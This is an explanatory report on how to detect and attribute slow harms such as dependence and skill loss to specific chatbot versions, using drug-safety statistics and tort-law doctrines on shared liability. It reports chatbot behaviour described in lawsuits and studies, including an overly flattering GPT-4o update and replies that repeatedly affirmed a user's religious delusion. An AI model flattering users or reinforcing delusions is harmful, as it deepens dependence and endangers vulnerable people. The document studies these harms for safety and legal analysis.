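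Nobody knows from the reports how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate a rate of harm. They ask instead whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which needs four counts. Suppose a register of chatbot harms contains these reports:

| | Dependence | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
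| One version | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| All other versions | c = 60 | d = 740 |

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 160) / (60 / 740) = 3.1

The 95 percent confidence interval comes from the same counts:

exp[ ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ] = 2.0 to 4.8

*Ophthalmic corticosteroids-related adverse events* (Liu, Wang and Cao, 2024) uses a common threshold for a signal, which requires at least three reports of the reaction and an interval entirely above 1. The invented version easily meets both conditions.

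This version's ratio is high because people reported so few other problems with it. The ratio does not mean that its users are three times as likely to become dependent. If it had as many users as all the other versions combined, its 40 dependence reports against their 60 would mean fewer reports per user. A version with fewer faults can therefore produce a stronger signal for the faults it still has.

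The result also depends on what else is in the database. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compared FAERS with Japan's equivalent. For clozapine, an antipsychotic that slows the gut, the ROR was 3.7 in FAERS and 15.3 in the Japanese data. Both ratios point to the same problem, but neither measures the size of the risk.

### What publicity does to a signal

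Suppose a news story about the version prompts forty more of its users to report dependence. The count rises from 40 to 80 and the ROR doubles to 6.2, although the version has harmed nobody new. The confidence interval also rises, to 4.2–9.0, because it accounts only for chance.

Publicity can also hide a signal. If users instead file 160 extra complaints about the version's tone, the original ROR of 3.1 falls to 1.5. A chatbot that many people complain about for other reasons could therefore look less likely to cause dependence.

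The effect can be large. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug used in New Zealand, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the brand name and the active ingredient. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. In a 2009 *BMJ* article, Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie found that reporting was highest where media coverage was most intense. Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but a rise that large mostly reflects a change in who reported.

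An analyst who knows why each person reported can leave out the reports that news coverage prompted and recalculate the ratio. Few forms ask.

### Why slow, common harms go unreported

A harm reaches a register only if someone notices it, suspects the product and reports it. Even for drugs, a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported.

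Slow harms can fail at every step. The table uses invented figures:

| | Sudden crisis | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 80% | 20% |
| They suspect the chatbot | 50% | 10% |
| They report it | 10% | 5% |
| Share of cases reported | 4% | 0.1% |
| Cases behind four reports | 100 | 4,000 |

On these figures, four reports of each kind would hide a fortyfold difference in the number of people harmed.

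Common problems are also harder to attribute to a product. A doctor who sees a very rare anaemia will look for an unusual cause, whereas loneliness and poor writing have many ordinary causes. Using the ROR to compare versions also cannot detect a harm they all share. If every chatbot version causes dependence equally often, dependence will tend to make up a similar share of the reports for each, and the ratio will be close to 1.

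News coverage has the same bias towards sudden events. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* that media reports concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Those cases deserve the attention, but a register built from the news will contain few cases like Nadia's.

### Reports without usable dates

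To attribute a harm to a model version, investigators need to know when use began and when the harm appeared. Reports of drug reactions often lack one or both dates. Liu and Wu examined 106,660 pairs, each linking a report to a suspected drug. They could not use 54,371 pairs because a date was missing, and they dropped another 5,762 because the reaction came before the patient started the drug or more than ten years afterward. That left 43.6 percent of the pairs for analysis.

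Some long-term drugs had the lowest shares of pairs with usable dates. The share was 21 percent for adalimumab, which people often take for years, compared with 56 percent for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that people usually take briefly. But vedolizumab, another long-term treatment, reached 53 percent. If dates go missing more often when use began long ago, the remaining reports make harms seem to appear sooner than they do. The ten-year limit removes obvious errors, but also any reaction that really took that long.

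The children's reports had similar gaps. De Bie and colleagues could calculate how long a child had taken a drug for only 27 percent of the drug records (their abstract gives 20 percent). They had both the stopping date and the reaction date for 20 percent. In about a quarter of those, the reaction appeared after the child had stopped the drug, sometimes more than a year later. A form that includes only current use would miss these cases or attribute them to the wrong product.

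### What the AI registers record

Three public collections show what information is available about AI harms. Human editors at the AI Incident Database attach published sources to each incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to find and summarise news stories. The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts directly from affected people and those close to them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's proposed common form for reporting AI incidents.

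| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Human Line form for relatives and friends | OECD common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Product or model, if known; no separate field | Whatever the news stories name | Platform only | Optional |
| First use | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Onset | One incident date, which may be a publication date | Date of the event | "When did this happen?", in free text | Optional date of first known occurrence |
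| Source | Published reports, with author and date | Links to news stories | Relationship to the affected person | Required |

None of the four collects the date when the person first used the system, so none can give a time to onset. The common form has 29 items, but only seven are compulsory and the system's name is not one of them, so a report can meet the requirements without identifying the product. Perset and colleagues do allow countries to make more items compulsory.

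Medical researchers already have a stricter standard for their own studies of chatbots. The CHART checklist, which *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) reproduces, asks for the model's name and version identifiers. Even with this checklist, the paper gives the identifiers but not the dates of release or last update.

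The monitor's entry on GPT-4o, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, illustrates the gaps. It combines eight lawsuits into a single incident. Unlike many entries, it names the model, but it doesn't identify the snapshot or give dates for when any of the people began using GPT-4o or became ill.

A language model wrote both the entry's summary and the reasons given for classifying the story as an incident. The summary correctly describes the harms as allegations, but the reasons state as fact that the model's responses "directly contributed" to them. The summary also attributes GPT-4o's retirement to these concerns, whereas OpenAI cited how few people still chose the model in its announcement. An investigator should use the entry to find the original documents and should not rely on it for causal claims.

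Long-running cases can also appear more than once. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds news stories to an event for four days and is likely to misfile later stories about it as separate events. A slow harm that leads to a complaint, a lawsuit and then a verdict could appear as three incidents.

The AI Incident Database handles duplicates better, because its editors add later stories to the existing record. But slow harms are hard to record there, because each incident needs a specific event or a traceable episode. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to file a study as an "issue" rather than an incident if it reports only an overall pattern. The OECD monitor, by contrast, counted a study of Danish psychiatric patients as an incident (*AI Chatbots Linked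 to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, OECD, 2026). The entry's summary gives 54,000 as the number of patients studied, but not how many of them a chatbot had harmed.

If a newspaper reported Nadia's story, the AI Incident Database could probably include it as one traceable episode. The database's editors prefer to date an incident by when harm first occurred and use the publication date only as a last resort. But if the article gave no earlier date, her record would be dated late 2026, when she was using models released long after her writing began to decline. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a product is technically the same as an earlier one with the same name.

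The Human Line Project's reports come closer to providing the data needed to study slow harms. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from affected people and 90 from others. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months among the 64 reports that included it. Only 86 reports gave a usable date for when the harm began, and most of those dates were between April and September 2025.

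Morrin and colleagues mention the flattering GPT-4o update and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory, both in April 2025, as possible factors, and note that more people were using chatbots. The five-day update alone can hardly explain six months of cases. Another possible reason is that the project began collecting these reports in August 2025, when harms from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. Version histories would help separate these explanations, but the form for relatives and friends has a question about the platform and none about the version. The researchers present their results as preliminary signals, which seems right for unverified reports from people who chose to come forward.

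### Why counts are not rates

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether chatbots are becoming more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that raise the count:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

A search of the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. If use had doubled and growing press interest had tripled the share of cases that reached the news, the same sixfold rise would have occurred with no change in harm per use.

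Entries also vary in how many instances of harm they cover, so counting entries gives a very different picture of a year from counting instances. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the twelve entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six concerned individual people, while others summarised safety tests or large groups of users.

They propose estimating the amount of harm and the amount of use separately for each period, then comparing the trends. This cancels out under-reporting if the share of harms recorded stays constant. A burst of publicity changes that share, and so does growing awareness of a slow harm that people had ignored.

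### What companies have to report

AI companies receive complaints that never reach a newspaper, so their legal duties matter more than any public register. The main duties concentrate on severe events:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Would Nadia's harms count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health | Very unlikely |
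| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Very unlikely |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of crisis referrals and their suicide-prevention protocols, from July 2027 | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control | No |

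The EU definition does not require a harm to be sudden. If months of chatbot use led to a psychotic illness and a long stay in hospital, that could count as serious harm to health. But under Article 73, a provider has to report only once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for slow harms usually nobody has. General chatbots also fall outside the high-risk category unless someone uses them for a listed purpose, such as recruitment. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so anyone relying on Article 73 needs to check when it applies.

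SB 53 excludes gradual harm more directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Some loss of skill in each of a million people over two years would not qualify. SB 243 covers the relevant kind of product, but its yearly report covers suicide risk and not dependence. A rise in crisis referrals could also mean that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress.

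Mengesha and colleagues, who reviewed the rules as of May 2026, note that the EU's two kinds of report go to different bodies, which don't have to combine or publish them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is also limited to severe events at a few developers.

The EU's monitoring duties may be more useful for slow harms than its incident reports. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models must collect and analyse data after release, but the rules do not specify a method, so a company could comply by following users over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) goes further and urges companies to share anonymised reports with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases could reveal an early marker of harm.

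### A report form for slow harms

A better form would ask for the dates and model versions that existing forms omit. The draft below includes answers Nadia might give about her dependence. Only the five fields marked with asterisks are required, because a long compulsory form would put people off and an assessor can ask for the rest later.

| Field | Question | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter* | Who is reporting, and what prompted the report now? | Herself; she realised she had not asked a friend for advice in a year |
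| First use* | When did the person first use any AI assistant, and this one? | Late November 2024 for both |
| Versions* | Is there a company log? If not, which app, plan and models, and when? | Paid ChatGPT; GPT-4o until February 2026, apart from five days on GPT-5; then each default |
| Harm* | What has changed, and what evidence shows how things were before? | Less time with friends; call history from 2024 |
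| Onset* | What are the earliest and latest dates it could have begun? When did anyone notice? | Between August and December 2025; noticed in November 2026 |
| Use | How many hours a week, and for what, at first, at the peak and now? | 2, 10 and 8 hours; letters at first, then also personal matters |
| Other causes | What else changed, before or during use? | A quarrel with her sister; her closest friend moved abroad in September 2025 |
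| Breaks | Did the person ever stop, switch or go back? What happened over the next few months? | Switched often; never stopped for more than a few days |
| Follow-up | May the assessor ask the company for records and contact the person in six months? | Yes |

Asking for the earliest and latest possible dates matters because few people can name the day a slow harm began. Someone who would leave a single date field blank can often say "after the summer holiday and before Christmas". Analysts can use that range, which in Nadia's case rules out every model released in 2026 as the original cause.

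The form should also invite a second account from someone who knows the person. In Morrin and colleagues' study, loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in reports by relatives and others than in first-hand reports. The second-hand cases may have been more severe, but people who have lost insight are also unlikely to report it themselves.

### Assessing a single case

Drug safety assessors commonly use one of two methods to judge an individual report. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, sorts cases into categories that include certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The Naranjo scale, which Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, adds up points for the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

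Suppose Nadia's call history shows that her time with friends fell by a third in autumn 2025, and she scores 3.4 on the dependence scale. At the six-month follow-up, she says she stopped using chatbots for two months and regained most of the lost time with friends. She then went back to ChatGPT, and her time with friends fell again. The table gives two scores for her case, one for ChatGPT as a product and one for GPT-4o.

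| Naranjo question | Points available | ChatGPT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm appear after use began? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 if yes | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | −1 if yes, +2 if no | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 if yes, +1 if no | 0 | 0 |
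| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 if yes | +1 | +1 |
| Four other questions | Up to +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −4 to 13 | 5 (probable) | 2 (possible) |

The other four questions concern earlier conclusive reports, the drug's level in the blood, the effect of a higher or lower dose, and similar reactions in the past. The table scores them as unknown or not applicable.

The evidence from stopping and restarting supports a link with ChatGPT but not with GPT-4o in particular. Nadia moved straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, so a lack of improvement then would not rule out GPT-4o as the cause. When she restarted after her two-month break, she used a newer model.

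She can't go back to GPT-4o in the app to see whether the harm returns, and a developer snapshot would not fully recreate the version she used. Deliberately exposing her again to a suspected cause would also need a strong justification. A placebo test, in which she didn't know whether she was using GPT-4o or a substitute, would have the same problems.

If a model version is withdrawn before anyone has tried stopping and restarting its use, the case loses up to 4 points for improvement after stopping, return of the harm after restarting, and the placebo test. A blood test, worth another point, has no equivalent for chatbots. That leaves a maximum of 8 out of 13, so the case can never count as definite. Claude Opus 3 is an exception for now, because Anthropic still offers it to paying users.

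Naming one version also makes it harder to rule out other causes, because every other version the person used is then a possible cause. For Nadia, these include GPT-5 Instant, which may have answered some of her messages while she had GPT-4o selected.

The WHO-UMC system would probably lead to the same two verdicts, but it leaves more room for judgement. The Naranjo scale deducts a point for the friend's move abroad, even though the move is an unlikely explanation on its own because the friend was still abroad when Nadia's social life recovered. Even ChatGPT as a whole could not be rated a "certain" cause under the WHO-UMC system, because seeing less of one's friends is not a distinctive effect of any product.

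Both methods work well for reactions that fade when a drug leaves the body, but less well for harms that can outlast their cause, such as skill loss, and for people who find losing the chatbot distressing in itself. Nadia also knew when she had stopped, so she may have phoned her friends because she expected to need them.

For these reasons, two assessors should score each case independently and record where they disagree. Clinicians who read the Human Line reports agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

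### The probability of causation

A Naranjo score of 5 is not a probability. To estimate one, epidemiologists start from the relative risk (RR), the risk among people exposed divided by the risk among similar people who were not. They then calculate

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

In the earlier example of three versions, 130 people in the January group became dependent in the second half of the year, and 30 would have done so without a chatbot. The relative risk is 130 / 30, or 4.3. The chatbot accounts for the other 100 cases, so the probability that it caused the dependence of a person picked at random from the 130 is 77 percent. That probability would be 50 percent at a relative risk of 2 and 33 percent at 1.5.

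The formula requires a relative risk from a study that has accounted for other causes, so using a reporting odds ratio (ROR) instead is a mistake. The ROR of 3.1 from the start of this section would give a probability of 68 percent, and the forty reports that followed the news story would raise it to 84 percent even though nothing about any individual case had changed.

Even a sound relative risk can leave a wide range for the probability that an exposure caused a particular case. The French study of anti-TNF drugs and lymphoma found a ratio of 2.41. If that ratio is causal, the probability that the drug caused a given user's lymphoma is 59 percent, but the study's confidence interval gives a range of 38 to 73 percent.

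The figure of 77 percent is also an average over people who may differ greatly, so it can be wrong for any one of them. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people in the January group confided in the chatbot, and that all 100 extra cases occurred among them. Of the 30 cases that would have happened anyway, 6 were in this group. The probability is then 100 out of 106, or 94 percent, for someone who confided in the chatbot, and zero for someone who used it only for letters.

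The formula can also miss harm that would have happened anyway but that the product brought forward. Suppose the chatbot also made the other 30 people dependent in July instead of November. It would then have contributed to all 130 cases, but the six-month totals would be the same and the formula would still give 77 percent. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the late 1980s that population rates alone are not enough to determine how many cases an exposure hastened. If the exposure prevents no cases, the formula gives the minimum share of cases to which it contributed.

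The probability that a particular version caused a harm depends on what that version is compared with. Suppose version A triples the risk compared with using no chatbot, and version B quadruples it. For someone harmed while using only B, the probability that B caused the harm is 75 percent compared with using no chatbot, but 25 percent compared with using A, because the relative risk is then 4/3. Both figures are correct, so an assessor has to state which comparison applies.

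Nobody can yet calculate either figure for Nadia, because none of the chatbot studies described so far provides a causal relative risk for a year or more of use, let alone one for each version.

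## Dividing legal responsibility among versions and companies

A court may need to know which version caused the harm even when one company supplied every version, as in Nadia's case, because liability often depends on what was wrong with the product and what the company knew at the time. When several companies supplied the versions, which company pays can also depend on which version caused the harm.

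### When one company supplied every version

Claims against a product's maker usually concern a defect, what the company knew, or a missing warning. All three can change from one version to the next.

| Issue | What a court asks | Why the version matters |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Was the design unreasonably dangerous? | A flaw can be present in one version and largely gone from the next, as with emotional reliance in GPT-5 Instant between August and October 2025 |
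| Knowledge | What did the company know, or what could it have known, while it supplied the product? | A company may learn of a danger between two versions |
| Warning | Did the company tell users about the danger in time? | A warning that arrives with a later version does not help someone already harmed |

Suppose a company releases version A in January, finds in March that it makes some users dependent, and releases version B in April with the same flaw. People harmed by B have a strong argument that the company knew about the flaw. That argument is weaker for people whose harm began in February, although they may still be able to show that the company should have tested A for longer. Unlike a carmaker, a chatbot company supplies its product afresh every day, so if it kept A running after March, it did so knowing about the danger.

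Later versions can be evidence about earlier ones. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court let claimants in strict liability cases, who need not prove carelessness, cite a safer design that the maker adopted afterwards. US federal courts generally exclude such evidence as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products. This exclusion doesn't cover a safer version that came before the harmful one. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and restored the previous version, so it could hardly argue that a less flattering one was impossible. But this comparison only helps people harmed by that short-lived update.

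A claimant can avoid singling out one version by suing over something all the versions shared, such as the memory feature, or over the company's conduct, such as releasing model after model without studying long-term users. The claimant then has to prove that the shared feature or the failure to study users caused the harm. For Nadia, that might be easier than proving that a particular one of the fourteen versions did.

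### The cases against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve lawsuits about ChatGPT, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under coordination, one judge manages the pretrial work the cases share, but each claimant still has to prove their own case. By 1 December the group, known as JCCP 5431, had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

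The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the first eight cases all involved "the same version of that product". All eight concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. But GPT-4o changed several times that spring, so someone harmed during the flattering update in late April had used a different system from someone harmed in June. The lawyers did not need to show that the versions were identical. They cited a 1992 decision in which an appeals court allowed coordination of about 600 breast-implant cases, even though the implants came from several companies and had different designs.

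The most detailed account of harm across several models is in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint by a man who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. It describes these stages:

| Period | Model | Use described in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | GPT-4 | Once or twice a month, for meals, weightlifting and career advice |
| From May 2024 | GPT-4o | Several times a week after he started paying |
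| Autumn 2024 | GPT-4o | Health, medication and relationships |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o after updates in November and January | Religious questions, then hours of conversation about a belief that he was Jesus |

The complaint argues that GPT-4o changed Lines's relationship with the chatbot and that its updates deepened his dependence. This is a before-and-after comparison of one person, with the usual weaknesses. Lines was also diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024, and a manic episode can itself cause someone to talk for hours about religion. The replies quoted in the complaint are better evidence than the timing, because they show the chatbot repeatedly affirming his delusion, including when he expressed doubt.

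The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April 2025, four weeks after Lines's attempt. The admission may help show that the company's methods could produce a flattering model, though it does not describe the versions he used. An expert would need to test GPT-4o as it stood after the January update and, for his last conversations before the attempt, after the update of 27 March.

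Other claims are less specific about the model. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The lawyer for the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, told Fortune (2025) that their case would examine whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes months of conversations with GPT-4o before Joshua Enneking's death in August 2025.

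The coordinated cases now extend beyond GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports on the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had used ChatGPT since 2023. He died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. A later model must have generated the responses in his final conversations, so evidence about GPT-4o's flattery will not fully explain them.

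Paul Hebert's claim is closer to the slow harms that Nadia illustrates. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that Hebert, who has written a book about dependency, filed it without a lawyer on 6 May 2026 as a case related to the coordinated group. Most of the other claims concern psychosis, but his alleges that ChatGPT caused or worsened a spiral from March to August 2025, with a crisis in May. ChatGPT changed several times in those months, so a court would need his usage log to match the stages of the spiral with particular versions. Hebert says OpenAI acknowledged his data request within 43 seconds but had not fulfilled it more than four months later.

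In its November 2025 reply to the Raine family, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's two main points, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors dating from several years before he used it.

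The earlier risk factors make it more likely that the harm would have happened anyway. They aren't decisive, because a product can also push a vulnerable person into a crisis they would otherwise have avoided, and courts generally hold defendants responsible for harming someone who was already fragile. The 100 referrals are harder to interpret, because a count of good replies is weak evidence about the conversation as a whole. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in safety tests.

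OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service. If a court agrees, the claimants could lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove negligence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes how courts have split on this issue. One California judge ruled in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge decided to examine each feature of social media apps separately. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, which later settled, a Florida federal judge let product claims proceed in May 2025 because they concerned specific design features.

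Judging features separately would suit products that change often. A court could ask whether ChatGPT's memory was defective without treating each release as a new product, as long as the feature worked in much the same way across releases.

No court has decided whether any version of ChatGPT was defective or caused any of these injuries. Early in 2026, the Raine court had resolved neither question, according to an article on Mondaq, and in December the judges still had not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. The most notable ruling since the February order came in April, when federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The executor of the mother's estate has a separate case in the coordinated group, according to The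 Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over the company's claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In their complaints, the states also mention dependency and harm to critical thinking, and accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. A state that sues over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove which version injured which person. Because it can also win without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's dependence, a victory would be weak evidence of causation.

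### Social media apps that changed during use

Social media companies have already faced juries over products that changed while people used them. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims proceed. Two years later, she sent three cases to juries (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

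In March 2026 the first of those juries found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law.

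Both apps changed many times over the decade or so that she used them, but the jury divided responsibility between companies, not releases. Her lawyers focused on features that lasted for years, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The verdict suggests that claimants can win without naming a version if the harmful feature stays the same.

The verdict is a weaker precedent for a trait such as flattery, which can rise or fall with each update, than for endless scrolling, which an app either has or lacks. If OpenAI showed that flattery had halved halfway through someone's use, a jury might have to consider the two periods separately. The jurors reached the 70–30 split by weighing each company's fault, without using a formula. Fault is a judgement about conduct as well as cause, so the split should not be read as a measurement of how much harm each app did.

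### Why ordinary proof can fail

Suppose someone uses company A's chatbot for 12 months, then B's for 6 and C's for 6, and then suffers a loss of 100,000. A has 60 percent of the market, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Assume that one of the three caused the loss, and that each company's chance of being the cause is proportional to the months its chatbot was used.

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50 percent. Here the probability is exactly 50 percent for A and 25 percent each for B and C, so the claimant would lose against all three, even though one of them certainly caused the harm.

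Courts and legislatures have made several exceptions for injuries that appear long after their cause. Each exception divides the 100,000 differently.

### Market share and the drug DES

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters born from those pregnancies developed a rare cancer in their teens or twenties. About 200 companies had made the drug, often to the same formula, and by the time the cancers appeared, few families could find out which company had made the pills the mother took.

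In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a daughter could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made the pills. In 1988 the court added that each company owes only its own share. A claimant who sues companies with 90 percent of the market can therefore collect at most 90 percent of the loss.

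In the three-company example, A would pay 60,000, B 30,000 and C 10,000.

The dissenting judges objected that a company might pay for an injury it had not caused. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. This works only if every company's product is equally dangerous. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected the rule. New York went further in 1989 and made a company pay its share even if it could prove it had not made the pills in question.

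Market-share liability suits chatbots poorly. DES was one substance, while two chatbots can differ greatly in how much they flatter people. The cancer was so rare that DES was almost certainly the cause, whereas loneliness and poor writing have many causes. Most chatbot users also know which company's product they used. Dividing damages by market share would make a careful company with many users pay for harm caused by a careless company with few.

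The rule could be useful when a workplace assistant sends questions to several suppliers' models without recording which one answered. The best measure of each supplier's responsibility would then be its share of that assistant's replies, not of the whole market.

### Increased risk and asbestos

Mesothelioma is a cancer, usually of the lining of the lungs, that asbestos can cause decades after someone breathes it in. Many British workers with the disease had been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and no medical test could show which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed these workers to win a claim against an employer by proving that it had materially increased their risk.

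The Lords accepted that this could be unfair to an employer whose dust had caused no harm, but they thought it worse to let every employer escape liability because there had been more than one.

In Barker v Corus (2006), the Lords decided that each employer owed damages only in proportion to its share of the risk, based mainly on the length and intensity of exposure. In the example, A would pay 50,000 and B and C 25,000 each. As a result, workers lost part of their compensation whenever a former employer had gone bankrupt without traceable insurance, which is common after 40 years.

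Parliament reversed that result within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, someone with mesothelioma can collect full compensation from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. This protects the sick person, but a solvent company may have to pay the shares of several bankrupt ones.

The Act covers only mesothelioma, so Barker still applies to some other diseases. In a 2016 lung cancer case, Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks, six employers were together responsible for 35.2 percent of a man's exposure to asbestos. They had to pay the same share of the damages, £61,600 of £175,000.

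In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), California's Supreme Court held that a claimant with an asbestos-related cancer can succeed by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to the total dose, and so to the risk. The jury in that case had put the company's share of fault at 1.2 percent. Under California law, a claimant can collect all the economic losses, such as lost wages and medical bills, from any liable company, but each company owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

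It is uncertain whether courts would extend these rules to chatbots. English judges have kept the Fairchild exception narrow, applying it where the possible causes act in much the same way. In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but several unrelated conditions could also have caused the blindness. The Lords refused to assume that the oxygen had caused it. Nadia's case would resemble Wilsher if the other possible causes of her harm were a family quarrel and a friend's move abroad, and Fairchild only if they were other chatbots that flattered her in the same way.

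Claimants would also have to prove that chatbots increase the risk at all. Nobody doubted that asbestos did, but the evidence is still missing for slow-onset harms from chatbots.

### Last injurious exposure

American workers' compensation schemes often make one employer pay the whole award for a slow disease. The leading case is Travelers Insurance v. Cardillo (1955), which concerned workers who had lost their hearing. A federal appeals court held that the last employer to expose a worker to the hazard before the worker became aware of the disease was liable for the whole award. In the example, C would pay 100,000 and the others nothing.

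The rule is quick to apply, and a sick worker doesn't have to sue every past employer. Its defenders argue that the unfairness evens out, because each employer will be last in some cases and earlier in others. This argument is less convincing for chatbots, because newer companies will be last far more often if users tend to move to them from older ones.

The rule also has the same flaw as the current-exposure rule in drug safety, since it will usually assign a slow harm to a version released too late to have caused it. Some US states reduce the problem by excusing the last employer if it proves that its workplace could not have caused the disease. Without such an exception, a company might turn away a rival's heavy users, even if its own chatbot would be better for them.

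### Time on the risk

Insurers divide the cost of slow injuries according to how long each one provided cover, a method they call time on the risk. An American appeals court used it in Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations (1980), a dispute over asbestos claims. The manufacturer had to pay the share for the years when it was uninsured.

English courts apply a similar method to diseases that worsen with each exposure. In Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (2000), an employer was responsible for about half of a man's exposure to asbestos dust. The judge made it pay 75 percent of the damages to avoid undercompensating him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. Courts often use approximate fractions.

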